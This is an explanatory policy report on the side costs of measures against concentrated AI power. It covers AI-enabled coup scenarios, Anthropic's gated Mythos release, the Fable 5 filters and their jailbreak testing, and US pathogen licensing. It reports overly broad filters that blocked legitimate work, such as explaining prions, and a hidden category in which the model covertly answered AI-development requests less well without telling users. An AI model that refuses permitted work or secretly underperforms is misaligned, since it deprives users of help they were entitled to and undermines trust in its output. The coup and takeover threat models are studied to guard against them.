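# The Second-Order Costs of Reducing Concentrated AI Power

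## Concentrated AI power, the measures against it and their second-order costs

Concentrated AI power is control of the most capable AI systems, or of the means to build them, by so few companies or governments that others cannot hold those few in check. Power here means the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist, the sense Stead and Hobbs use in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, following the sociologist Max Weber. A few firms already hold most of the inputs to AI. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

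Governments, companies and researchers have proposed or adopted many measures in response. Some are meant to spread power. Others are meant to improve safety by limiting who may use the strongest systems, which can leave power more or less concentrated. Almost all also burden people who were not the target, and a measure can fail because of those burdens, not only because it is too weak.

### How AI concentrates power

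Rulers and owners have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out instructions, and workers to turn up. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a research report on how a small group might use AI to seize a state, argues that this dependence spreads power through society even under dictators, because each of those people can refuse. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a profile written for people choosing careers, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. AI that does people's work removes the dependence on them, so a leader with an AI workforce would have far fewer people to persuade.

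The same logic applies to taxation and armies. Governments have a selfish reason to keep citizens healthy and productive, since productive citizens pay taxes. That reason would weaken if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. According to Forethought, military coups rarely happen in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Robots and drones trained to obey one person would lack that loyalty, and a plotter might not need many of them, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stood aside. These scenarios all involve AI systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and most also require institutions to have deployed them.

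The other mechanism is that a lead in AI research may grow on its own, because AI systems help to build their successors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out when progress would accelerate without extra staff or chips. The analysis starts from algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. First, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and the strength of this effect is s. Second, better algorithms produce more capable models, which find better algorithms. If a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by a%, and a 1% gain in capability raises the pace of discovery by b%, the strength of this second effect is a × b. Progress accelerates when s + a × b exceeds 1 and fizzles out when the sum is below 1.

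Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress has not yet reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration. To reach it, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of model capability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported speed-ups among AI engineers suggest the gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues stress that the data are poor and that the gain has been rising lately, so they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation covers the pace of AI progress as a whole. For the leader to pull away, it would have to gain more from its own models than its rivals gain from theirs. That could happen because developers use models internally for months before releasing them, and Forethought notes that a few months could amount to an enormous gap once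 progress speeds up.

A leader also has less exotic options. Forethought lists buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds filing patents on an unprecedented scale and shaping national and international regulation while the advantage lasts. Regulation can therefore protect a strong actor's power as well as limit it.

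Concentrated AI power is not necessarily harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated access nor wide diffusion is automatically safe, and that anyone predicting catastrophe from concentration has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, identifies the worst cases as those where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate its terms, change provider or obtain a review.

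### Limiting the strongest, raising the others, binding use

Measures against concentrated AI power work in three ways. Some limit the strongest actor, for example by splitting up a company, capping what it may build, or not merging a country's AI developers into a single national project. Forethought advises governments against such a merger unless they need it to reduce other risks, because nobody outside the project would have the skill to check its work.

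Other measures increase the AI capabilities of those behind the leaders. A developer can publish an open-weight model, whose trained numerical parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes public AI infrastructure, meaning that governments pay for their own computing capacity so that states and citizens do not depend entirely on companies. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. The Lowy Institute's *power dilution and the ai chokepoint*, written for an Australian audience, argues that the more countries hold a stake, the harder it becomes for any one of them to dominate.

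The remaining measures restrict how holders of AI capability may use it, without changing who holds it. *The Digital Gorilla* gives the examples of independent oversight bodies with the power to compel evidence, and a ban on AI in criminal sentencing and asylum decisions. Proposals to prevent AI-assisted seizures of power, such as training military systems to refuse unlawful orders, mostly fall into this group too.

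Many measures do two of these things at once. Giving auditors access to a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) strengthens the auditors and helps them enforce rules on the model's owner. A measure that constrains one actor may also free another. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for executives to grab power but easier for officials to do so.

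### Whose access does a limit cut?

"Limits on access" can mean limits on the strongest actor, which narrow the gap between that actor and everyone else, or limits on everyone else, which widen it. Much of the disagreement about AI policy involves this ambiguity.

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Actor A has a capability of 100 on some scale and actor B has 40.

| Measure (invented figures) | A | B | Ratio of A to B | Total |
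|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 140 |
| Cap A at 70 | 70 | 40 | 1.75 | 110 |
| Raise B to 70 | 100 | 70 | about 1.4 | 170 |
| Cut B to 20 | 100 | 20 | 5 | 120 |

Capping A and cutting B both lower the total, and officials could describe either as restricting access to dangerous technology. But the cap lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.75, while the cut doubles it to 5. Raising B narrows the gap most in this example, but it also puts the most capability into circulation, which is dangerous if B includes criminals. A rule on use leaves the ratio at 2.5 and, if it works, limits what A may do with its 100. The example shows only the direction of each effect, because real capability is not a single number and no particular ratio marks the point at which B can hold A to account.

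Many current proposals resemble the last row more than the second. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would keep educational AI widely available, match research models to researchers' needs, and reserve frontier capability for vetted organisations. The aim is safety, since nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the proposal would worsen the ratio because organisations in the top tier would keep everything while those outside fell further behind with each new model. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects that this approach lets "a handful of private companies decide who can work at the frontier". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) makes the same objection to the gated releases of 2026, in which a developer opened a model only to selected users, although it grants that a temporary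 restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

Some people deliberately try to widen the gap between the leading AI actor and its rivals. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for withholding advanced chips from a foreign rival's AI industry during a "critical period", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He also asked for "guardrails for everyone" and for legislation to protect civil liberties at home. His position is coherent if one trusts the leading actor, under suitable constraints, more than the one behind it. Whether it reduces concentration depends on which two actors one compares.

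A limit may also delay defenders more than the adversaries it targets. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) considers a developer that withholds a model useful for both attack and defence. Well-funded adversaries can look for a substitute by stealing the model, buying access through intermediaries, using a comparable foreign release, or training a copy on the model's outputs (distillation). Small defenders, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software, often have none of these options. Commey assigns each group a constant yearly rate of finding a substitute and shows that withholding gives adversaries a time advantage exactly when their rate is higher. At illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of adversaries would have a substitute, compared with 50% of defenders.

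In that case, release would add more to the defenders. But in another of Commey's cases, where adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders over a year. Casual wrongdoers, who would hardly have found a substitute otherwise, gain nearly the full value of the released model. A narrower gap can therefore come with greater overall danger, and Commey's model does not support a general verdict for or against release.

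### The costs and why they are hard to measure

A second-order cost is one that falls on people a measure did not target, or that arises from how people respond to the measure. Three kinds recur in the history of technology controls.

A security cost is added risk of attack, misuse, theft or weakened defence that a measure causes. The Stimson Center, for example, argues that effort spent keeping AI models away from attackers takes money and attention away from repairing vulnerable software. An efficiency cost is output, speed or money lost because of a measure, including through duplicated work. Forethought concedes that its own proposals have efficiency costs: an AI system that refused every request resembling an attempt to plant a hidden loyalty in a model would also refuse researchers who study how to detect such loyalties. An access cost is legitimate use that a measure prevents, delays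 or makes more expensive. A single refusal can cause all three, as when a hospital's security engineer cannot get access to a model, has to search for flaws by hand, and so leaves one unfixed for longer.

Rules can also cause displacement, in which users or producers move to suppliers that the rules do not reach. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that US restrictions on closed models will push other countries towards open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. Rules can also cause entrenchment, in which large existing firms grow stronger because their smaller rivals find the rules harder to bear. Even a leading firm may acknowledge this problem. A commentary in Lawfare notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly said regulation should spare young AI companies that do not work at the frontier.

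These effects are hard to estimate, mainly because there is no record of what would have happened without the rule. Prevented attacks and research projects that never began leave no trace. Several causes also usually act at once. If a ministry in Latin America adopts a Chinese open-weight model after a US restriction, the reason may be the one RUSI gives, but it may also be that closed models often cost more and adapt less well to local needs, as the Stimson Center observes. The ministry might have made the same choice without the restriction.

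For now, formal models are mainly useful for identifying what would need to be measured. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Keeping the model under the developer's control came out best in 18.3% of them. That share fell to 7.7% when Commey narrowed the range of assumptions and rose to 32.3% when he widened it. These percentages are not probabilities, and they mostly reflect the analyst's choice of range.

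### The case for acting despite the costs

Advocates of action argue mainly that concentrated AI power could be irreversible. Ordinary policy mistakes get corrected by voters, rivals, strikes or the death of a leader. 80,000 Hours argues that extreme concentration could disable all of these checks, because strikes and uprisings lose their force when machines do the work and the fighting, and an AI-run government could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after he died. It cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group without checks may do. On this view, a society should accept some certain, moderate losses now to avoid a small chance of a permanent loss.

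The advocates also argue for acting early. Forethought wants protections in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup, because whoever holds such a system could then block them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI models, which went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Forethought argues that the protections don't have to be perfect, because many people who might seize power would do so only if they had an easy opportunity. It adds that even powerful leaders have an interest in such protections while nobody knows who will end up ahead.

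80,000 Hours acknowledges three objections to its own case. A sole developer would feel no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and fewer holders of dangerous capabilities would mean fewer chances of misuse. Loud warnings about power grabs might also start a scramble for power. 80,000 Hours replies that regulation and international coordination can manage the risks from competition and misuse without a monopoly, but admits that it does not know whether concentration would raise or lower the other risks from AI on balance.

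The argument from irreversibility is a good reason to act early, but a much weaker guide to which measure to choose, because it applies equally to a measure that works and one that only sounds protective. Forethought itself takes costs into account, since overcautious rules that slow legitimate work are harder to introduce and give a leader who wants to remove them a respectable excuse.

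## Company limits on who may use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to sell to the public. The model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, and Anthropic feared what attackers would do with it. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to a selected group of organisations, which burdened those outside the group. In June it put a comparable model, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, but with filters that passed risky requests to a weaker model. These filters burdened paying customers who did particular kinds of work.

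### Project Glasswing

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

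Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

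Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on the code of any of the new members could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Prioritising them is reasonable, but it favours large organisations. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. With about 200 members, the programme reached at most one in a thousand of them.

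The members found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Far fewer repairs followed when Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and which often depend on volunteers.

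| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source code, to 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real flaws | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

Maintainers had repaired 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Across flaws of every severity, the share was about 6% (97 of 1,596 reports), according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Anthropic gives three reasons for the low count. Many reports were recent, and maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Some repairs happen without an announcement, so the count may miss them. Maintainers were also overloaded, partly by many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic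 to slow down.

Companies with their own engineers did better, even with a weaker model. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7, repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic credits the speed largely to these firms fixing their own code. The two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the contrast suggests that having enough people to make repairs mattered at least as much as the model's strength.

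The security specialist Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic answers that publishing the details before users have installed repairs would help attackers. The two sides disagree less about the model's strength than they seem to, because Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, and claims an advantage mainly with the most sophisticated ones and with exploitation. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep attacks, which supports the claim about exploitation but is weak evidence about finding flaws. If Schneier is right, attackers already have much of the capability that limiting access to Mythos is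 meant to keep from them.

### How much a head start is worth

The argument for gating is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use similar models to exploit them. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse.

Assuming defenders repair half the remaining flaws every three months, they would repair a share of 1 − (1/2)^(t/3) in t months. A lead of four months would let them repair about 60% of the flaws, and seven months about 80%. Anthropic's range of 6 to 12 months would let them repair between 75% and 94%.

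The gains shrink as the lead grows. Extending a lead from four months to seven adds 20 percentage points, while extending it from 12 to 15 adds only three. Each extra month still disadvantages the people without access, so even by the argument for limiting access, the limits should be temporary.

The repair figures from May cannot confirm the assumed rate. At that rate, defenders would repair 14% of a batch of flaws within about three weeks of receiving it, and many of Anthropic's reports may have been that recent. Anthropic also gives an average repair time of two weeks for serious flaws, but that average presumably counts only flaws already repaired, which are likely to be the easy ones.

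The calculation also treats every flaw as equally dangerous and equally likely to get attention. An attacker may need only one flaw, and the last 20% may be in old software that nobody maintains. Users also have to install each repair, which Anthropic notes often takes a long time, and new code brings new flaws. The formula covers only software whose maintainers have access or receive reports from someone who does. If they look after half of the vulnerable code, four months of work repairs 30% of the total, not 60%.

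Restricting access also doesn't guarantee that defenders will stay ahead of attackers. In Commey's model, a well-funded attacker may find a substitute sooner than a small defender does. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by the Stimson Center, estimates that open models trail the leading closed ones by only six to nine months. Three security groups concluded in a joint report, described by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them.

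These omissions weaken the estimate more than they weaken the case for briefly restricting access. Maintainers learned of some 530 serious flaws while few outsiders had a comparable tool, and a public launch in April would have given attackers the same tool on the same day as defenders. But the bottleneck was repair, and Anthropic's support went mostly towards finding flaws, with $100 million in free use of a model compared with $4 million in money that could pay people. Partners did also use the model to write repairs. Anthropic said it would shift its support towards repair, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* describes a fund that open-source projects can apply to.

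### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic at first offered only to Glasswing members. Fable differs in having stricter classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests. When they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions.

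Outside testers seeking a reward spent over 1,000 hours trying to defeat the filters and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and on 12 June the US government restricted both models because of a reported jailbreak.

Much of the burden fell on legitimate users. Anthropic admitted that it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the model sooner, and most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. Silicon Canals reported that Fable could not even explain what a prion is (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) and passed the question to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

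The 5% figure is an average over all users, so it understates this burden. A biochemist would run into the filters constantly, even though a novelist might never see them. Anthropic's own scientists faced no such limit. Anthropic reported in the launch announcement that its protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Outside biologists had to wait for a programme that would at first admit only a small number of researchers.

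Anthropic had evidence for setting broad limits. It tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The Mythos models did better than specialised protein models, although nobody had trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic also pointed out that an answer from Opus 4.8, a capable model, is much better than a refusal. A blocked user therefore loses the difference in quality between the two models' answers, which is small for a textbook question and larger for difficult research.

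Customers lost privacy even if their requests were never filtered. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it would use the data only for safety and would log every time a person looked at it.

### The hidden category

Anthropic disclosed a fourth category on page 13 of the system card, the 319-page document that reports the model's tests and risks. It covered requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that prepare training data, linking many chips for a training run, or designing AI chips. The programmer Simon Willison published the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Fable still answered these requests itself, rather than another model taking over, but it answered less effectively and the user received no notice. Anthropic's methods included rewriting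 the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, and making small changes to its trained parameters.

The Stimson Center mistakenly describes the hidden category as distillation. Distillation was one of the categories in which users received a notice, and Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) still lists it separately from the hidden category. The difference matters for the question of power because a filter against distillation stops people from copying Claude, whereas the hidden limit withheld help from people building their own models.

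Anthropic said it worried that Claude might speed up other developers whose systems would carry similar risks without similar protections, although it was unsure how severe this danger was. Its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that filters would hold back those most willing to break the terms. Keeping the limits secret presumably helped too, since people who do not know they have hit a limit have no reason to look for a way around it.

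Critics objected immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Lambert, who called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who called it "shockingly hostile". Secret limits are especially damaging to research because a scientist who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the developer has suppressed it. This makes any measurement of the model in that field doubtful.

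Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that on 11 June Anthropic apologised and told WIRED it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It would now visibly send flagged requests in this category to an Opus model, as it did with other flagged requests. Anthropic kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the original policy would have affected about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures show that the policy would have restricted customers as a whole very little, but they are a poor guide to its effect on the concentration of AI power, because few people can build a rival model or closely study how such models work. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*,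 Lambert argues that the small group that spreads understanding of AI beyond the leading companies helps to keep the technology safe. Anthropic replies that the filter is narrow and should leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected. But its own staff faced no such filter, and the system card lists AI research among their uses of Mythos 5.

Another objection is that the rule restricts competition. A company that sold programming tools and forbade customers to write rival software with them would look as if it were protecting its market, whatever reason it gave. Anthropic had itself benefited from open research, including the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its safety reason may be sincere, but the rule also serves its commercial interest, and outsiders cannot tell how much each counted.

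### From invitation to application

Security workers have been able to apply for access since 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers of vetted access, with looser filters for applicants who pass a check of their identity and purpose. A "red team" in the table is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Most users | Target for a decision |
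|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

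This makes access much broader than it was in April. An independent researcher or volunteer maintainer with a paid account and a government photo ID can now apply for the lowest tier, which includes the Mythos models. People who use the tools only to defend their own systems were previously excluded and now face some paperwork and a short wait, although Anthropic warns that the filters may still block permitted work.

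Higher access tiers have stricter requirements. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs a recognised credential, such as an industry accreditation or public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report or client reference. New firms therefore have to wait to qualify, while established ones already have the documents they need. A firm also needs separate approval to use the models on behalf of its clients, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers write their own prompts to the model. These rules have a security purpose, because each resale makes misuse harder to trace, but they may entrench established security companies.

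The programme also moved the line between restricted and public capability. Anthropic's page on a later version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, compares several models on rediscovering known software flaws. Claude Opus 5.5, which is on general sale, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 78.3%. So within months of the first restricted release, an ordinary commercial model had underlying abilities to match a restricted one. Filters are now most of what separates the public from vetted users, so security depends more on whether those filters work.

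Some customers get a model's results without direct access to the model. For example, Claude Security, which now runs on Mythos 5.2, scans a company's code and suggests repairs. This spreads much of the defensive benefit while giving users less chance to direct the model at someone else's software.

According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), OpenAI also runs a trusted-access programme to select the defenders who may use its strongest cyber abilities. It appears to separate these abilities from its general model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.2 with rival models uses Astra for most tests but a version called GPT-6 Cyber for a cybersecurity test.

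### Who should run the gate

Axios argues that selective access has created a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Companies used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on whether an AI developer gives them access to its models. The security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among Glasswing's first partners, but their smaller rivals were not. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were also partners. Glasswing thus narrowed the gap between Anthropic and some of the largest technology companies, but widened the gap between those companies and everyone outside the project. The October tiers have since reversed part of that widening.

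Konwinski objects to Anthropic's claim to authority more than to any single decision. He thinks the company was wrong to assume that it had the right to decide on the hidden category, and that reversing the policy did not correct that error. He also argues that safety comes from many people finding and correcting mistakes, which cannot happen when the most advanced models are closed. He proposes a research commons, in which public and philanthropic money would give scientists from many institutions large-scale computing power and access to the best models. He admits that it could not match the budgets of the largest companies. It would help researchers more than defenders, and it would leave open the immediate question of who should receive a tool that can break into other people's systems.

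The Stimson Center fears that even if Anthropic acted in good faith, its precedent could let a less scrupulous company cite safety to control who uses AI and what answers they get. The center also argues that gating diverts effort from repairs, and it points to the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, for 2027. That proposal is weak evidence, because nothing indicates that gated releases caused it, and Glasswing brought new money and attention to repairs. The precedent is the more serious worry, because the hidden category showed within weeks how easily a developer can extend limits from hacking and biological weapons to competition with itself.

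The developers' main reply is that the limits are temporary. Anthropic said in April that it eventually wanted users to have models of this class at scale, and that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the best place for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Access has widened since then, which partly supports this reply. Membership grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months, general sale with safeguards followed a week later, and open applications came in October. But the October programme has no independent body. Anthropic still assesses the applicants and can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

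*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes taking that decision away from developers. A regulating body would rate each system on four criteria: its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of the field it serves, and its intended use and safety record. It would then assign the system to the highest tier that any of the four indicates. The paper favors independent evaluators as judges over developers, who are fast but unchecked, and legislators, who have authority but set slow and coarse thresholds. Independent evaluators would remove the conflict of interest that made the hidden category so suspect, but capability would remain concentrated, and they would need enough skilled staff to keep pace with releases only months apart.

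The US government is currently the only outside participant in Anthropic's programme, and it helps review every application for the top tier. That adds a check on the company, but it also gives officials a say over which organisations, in the US and abroad, may test critical systems with the strongest tools. The programme's rules don't include an outside appeal, though a rejected applicant may apply to Anthropic again after seven days.

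## US licences for research on dangerous pathogens since 2001

Since 2003, scientists in the United States have needed government clearance to work with the microbes that cause anthrax, plague or Ebola, and their laboratories have had to register. The rules apply to "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official list. They are the closest precedent for vetted access to AI, and researchers have tried to measure the burden they impose.

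### What the rules require

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier. No law forbade him to own the bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress responded with a law in 1996 (Morse 2015, *Pathogen Security*). From 1997, only laboratories that shipped or received a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

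The weakness of that arrangement became clear in 2001, when someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail. Twenty-two people fell ill, and five of them died. The FBI asked the CDC which laboratories held the strain used in the letters, but the CDC knew only of those that had transferred samples since 1997.

Congress then passed the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, which barred several groups from possessing select agents, including people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, anyone who had been involuntarily committed to a mental institution, and nationals of countries that the US government considered sponsors of terrorism, unless those nationals were permanent US residents. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any select agents they possessed and allowed officials to inspect the laboratories.

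The CDC decides which agents that threaten people to list by considering how severe the disease is, how easily it spreads and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. The Department of Agriculture adds agents that threaten animals and crops. In early 2015 the list had 65 entries, including smallpox, ricin and the virus that causes foot-and-mouth disease.

Each person who needs access must pass a security risk assessment. A designated official at the laboratory makes the request, the applicant submits a form and fingerprints, and an FBI unit reviews the file, according to *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity*. Laboratories must also keep inventories and get approval for transfers. By the end of 2012, over 400 facilities and about 13,000 people had approval.

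At first the same controls applied to every agent. In 2012 the government added stricter ones for 13 "Tier 1" agents, including anthrax and Ebola. Laboratories that hold these need three physical barriers, an intrusion alarm and a security force that can arrive within 15 minutes. They must also assess the character and behaviour of staff before granting access, and keep doing so afterwards.

Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that in the draft rules of December 2002, the government estimated first-year costs of between $23,400 and $730,400 for each of more than 1,500 institutions. The FBI then fell behind with its checks, and The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs* reports that the government had to offer provisional access to researchers who had filed their paperwork on time.

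### More papers, at a higher price

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) examined how the two laws affected research on anthrax and Ebola. They counted scientific papers before and after 2002, excluding types the rules would not affect, such as review articles. They used shared authorship to trace collaboration and two databases of research grants to compare the number of papers with funding. For comparison, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules do not cover. A change that also appeared in *Klebsiella* research would probably have a cause other than the rules.

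The number of papers published each year on the two select agents rose markedly after the laws took effect, but funding rose much faster. The first two columns of figures below are the study's averages, as Morse reports them, and the other columns come from dividing those averages.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Funding per paper, before | Funding per paper, after | Increase |
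|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues describe this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive. After adjusting for that general rise, anthrax papers became about 3.7 times as expensive and Ebola papers about 1.5 times.

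Collaboration fared better than critics of the rules had feared. More organisations took part and they worked together more often, although Dias and colleagues had expected a few large institutions to become gatekeepers. Papers written jointly by US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola but rarer in the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The rules weigh most heavily on work with such bacteria, so they are not an obvious explanation for that decline. Dias and colleagues also found that authors entered and left select agent research faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

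Interviews help to explain the extra cost. In Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, said every researcher she spoke to complained of paperwork. Some said their work took twice as long and that research money went on cameras, guards and walls. Scientists had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said clearance for its highest-security laboratory had taken about a month in 1998. By 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the less secure training laboratory. The Army's rules are stricter than the federal ones, which accounts for some of that delay.

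Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft, and Morse adds other possible causes. The study did not account for changes in the kind of research, the price of laboratory animals, or the cost of animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. Universities had also begun to charge more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the first rules, so he is not neutral, but his objections are reasonable.

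The sudden growth in funding is a bigger problem. The National Academies' *United States High-Containment Biological Labs and Regulations* lists two national laboratories and 13 regional ones that the government's infectious disease institute helped build. If the grant totals included such projects, they counted money that could not produce papers until the buildings opened. Newcomers also need time to train, and funders with more money may support weaker projects. Papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without new rules, and a comparison with *Klebsiella* research, which presumably did not share in the biodefence funding, cannot correct for that. The interviews leave little doubt that the rules made research more expensive, but the study cannot show how much of the increase they caused.

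### Collections destroyed and laboratories that left

The rules also burdened people who published little or nothing. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their microbe collections rather than register them when the rules came into force, though no reliable count exists. Losing a collection can matter years later, when someone needs an old strain to trace an outbreak. Morse replied that officials worked hard to place unwanted collections elsewhere, and that nobody knows how many had already disappeared for lack of funding.

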